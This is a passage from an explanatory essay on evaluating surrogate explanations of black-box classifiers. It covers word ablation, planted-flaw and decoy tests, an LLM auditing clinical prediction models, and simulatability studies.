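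The average change can be misleading here. Deleting "not" raises the log-odds by 8 in half the cases and lowers them by 8 in the other half, so the mean is zero, as the surrogate predicts. Researchers should compare the changes text by text, or at least report the mean absolute change as well as the mean.

The test must also include words to which the surrogate gives little weight. If only the most heavily weighted words had been tested, "good" and "bad" would have passed in 90% of reviews and "not" would never have been tested. It is reasonable to test the top 20 words, 20 common words with weights near zero, and any words that stand out in cases where the surrogate and the network disagree.

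If the interface returns only labels, a word can affect the network's log-odds but rarely change the label. Deleting a word that adds 0.5 to the log-odds changes the label only where the log-odds lie between 0 and 0.5, which might be 3% of reviews. The number of label changes should therefore be compared with the number the surrogate predicts for the same reviews, not with the total number of reviews.

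Deleting a word can leave an ungrammatical text, and the network may react to the broken grammar instead of the missing word. Swapping in a similar word avoids most of this problem. Replacing "newsletter" with "bulletin" keeps the sentence intact, and the network's log-odds should still drop if it relies on "newsletter" itself. If the surrogate predicts a drop of 1.5 but the network's average drop is 0.1, the word probably merely co-occurs with positive labels, or has its weight in the surrogate because it cancels noise in other words, as in the analysis by Haufe and colleagues. Swapping random words of similar frequency shows how much change to expect from editing alone.

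Many studies test the ranking of words by relevance rather than the individual predictions. Arras and colleagues deleted up to 50 words per message, the most relevant first, and the network's accuracy fell much faster than when they deleted random words. One can test a surrogate the same way, by deleting words from the target model's input in the order the surrogate ranks them.

However, beating random deletion is a low bar. To change BERT's label on film-review sentences, Zafar and colleagues had to remove 22% of the words in SHAP's order, but 61% in random order. When they replaced the trained top layers with random ones, SHAP's order still needed only about half as many deletions as random order. They treat this as a failed test, which seems harsh, because a network with random top layers still computes its output from the input, and a good method should find the words that output depends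 on. But the result does show that a good deletion score is no evidence that the words reflect anything the network learned from its training data.

The true-label control is a more demanding baseline for a surrogate. If deleting the control's top words changes the network's labels as often as deleting the surrogate's top words, then fitting the surrogate to the network's outputs has not helped to find the words that influence the network.

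### Planting a flaw to see whether the surrogate finds it

Ablation can test the rules a surrogate contains, but it can't count the rules nobody thought to test. Researchers can look for such omissions by planting a known flaw. They add a rare word to most of the positive training reviews, train the network, and insert the word into new reviews to confirm that the network has learned the shortcut. They then fit the surrogate as usual and check whether the word appears near the top of its list of important words.

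A decoy tests for the opposite error. After recording the network's labels, the auditor adds a different rare word to many of the reviews labelled positive, then fits the surrogate to the altered texts with the old labels. The network labelled the reviews before the decoy was added, so the decoy cannot explain any of those labels. The surrogate will still give the decoy a large weight, because it appears only in reviews labelled positive. A good auditing procedure should flag the planted shortcut and then reject the decoy at the ablation stage.

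Auditors can't retrain a commercial model, but they can plant a flaw in its output. A small program between the model and the person running the test could add 1 to the log-odds whenever a review contains both "slow" and "ending". Liu and Yang (November 2026) used this approach in a blind test in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*. Their tabular data came from a trial of 19,435 stroke patients, with 25 inputs such as age, blood pressure and level of consciousness.

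They trained four kinds of model to predict two outcomes, which gave eight clean models. They then made three flawed copies of each:

- One copy underestimated the risk of a subgroup by 1 in log-odds. Two or three conditions defined the subgroup, for example an age limit together with a symptom.
- One copy reversed the effect of an established risk factor.
- One copy had a sudden step of 1 in log-odds at some value of age, blood pressure or time since the stroke.

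The auditor, OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra, could only send inputs and receive predictions. It audited each of the 32 models three times, and each time it had to return a surrogate made of linear terms, hinges and products, together with a list of problems.

The language model found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, or 96%. The three runs on a given model always agreed, so it found 23 of 24 flaws, with a 95% confidence interval from 80% to 99%. The one it missed was the smallest of the reversals. A script that Liu and Yang wrote for the three kinds of flaw found all 24. The script had a list of established risk factors, while the language model had to rely on its own knowledge of them. However, the prompt had told the language model which three kinds of problem to report, so the study did not measure how often it would find a kind of flaw it hadn't been told about.

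| | Language model's surrogate | Analyst's surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Mean *R*² for log-odds | 0.976 | 0.959 |
| Mean absolute error in log-odds | 0.126 | 0.186 |
| Number of terms | 128 (median) | 42 |

Near a probability of 50%, errors of 0.126 and 0.186 correspond to about 3 and 5 percentage points. The neural networks were the hardest to imitate, and the language model's surrogates had an average error of 0.269. Liu and Yang point out that nobody can read 128 terms at a glance, but that a shorter surrogate would be less faithful.

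The analyst's surrogate is the more useful of the two for judging fidelity. Apart from two interactions chosen in advance, it adds up separate effects, so it could not represent a planted subgroup exactly. Its *R*² was still at least 0.904 for every model. By a rough calculation, raising the log-odds by 1 for 10% of patients adds 0.1 × 0.9 × 1² = 0.09 to the variance of the log-odds. If the total variance is 1.5, a surrogate that misses the shift completely can still have an *R*² of 1 − 0.09/1.5 = 0.94, even though its predicted odds for those patients are too low by a factor of 2.7.

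The language model also reported many problems that were not serious. Of the 1,089 reports that Liu and Yang could check on the models, 655 (60%) failed the check. Most of these described something real but small, such as the tiny steps that tree-based models always contain. Another 164 reports, 15% of those checked, described something that the check did not find in the model. The planted flaw nearly always came first in the list, but 21 of the 24 runs on clean models also produced at least one report of a problem. Someone who read these lists without testing the items would therefore find fault with almost every model.

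A text audit would be harder. The stroke models have 25 named inputs, which a program can vary freely. A film review draws on thousands of words, any of which a planted rule might depend on, and most combinations of them are gibberish. The follow-up is just as easy, though, because an auditor can check each reported problem by editing a few hundred reviews and querying the model again.

### Whether people can predict the model

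A surrogate can also pass all these tests and still not help its readers. The usual measure of usefulness is *simulatability*, or how well a person can predict the model's output using the explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) distinguishes two versions. In forward simulation, people see an input and an explanation and predict the output. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output, and predict what the model will do after a change to the input.

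In the negation example, a person who follows the surrogate's weights gets 90% of the forward predictions right. The same person also predicts that removing "not" from "not good" changes nothing, which is always wrong. A person without the explanation would probably do better on both tests by guessing that the network treats "not good" as people do. An explanation should therefore be scored by how much better people predict the model with it than without it.

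Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran both kinds of test on text and tabular data, and designed them to isolate the effect of the explanations. They compared LIME, three other methods and a combination of all four. The explanations rarely led to clear improvements in people's predictions. LIME helped people predict classifiers of tabular data, but the study found no clear evidence that it helped with text. Prototype-based explanations helped in the counterfactual tests.

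They also asked people to rate the explanations, and the ratings did not predict which ones helped. So we should be cautious about judging explanations by how sensible they look. Arras and colleagues preferred the network's words to the SVM's partly because the network's were closer to the topic, but people can enjoy reading a list of sensible words and still be unable to predict the next decision.

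Later work has extended these tests to current language models. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* describes a study by Limpijankit and colleagues (2025) that applied the counterfactual test to longer generated answers and found that explanations helped more on skill-based tasks than on knowledge-based ones. Researchers also use a second language model in place of the person, because human tests are slow and expensive.

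Such simulators can, however, bypass the explanation, as the full title of *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* states. A capable language model can often label a film review without help, and two capable models will usually agree, so the simulator's predictions may be excellent whatever the explanation contains. One control is to give the simulator an explanation from a different review, or a surrogate's word list with the signs reversed. If its predictions are just as good, it was not using the explanation.

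Human and automated tests are more informative when they focus on cases where an ordinary reader would guess the network's output incorrectly. If a network has learned to treat "newsletter" as praise, people who don't know this will mispredict how it classifies a harsh review with "newsletter" at the end, but seeing an accurate surrogate should prevent that mistake.
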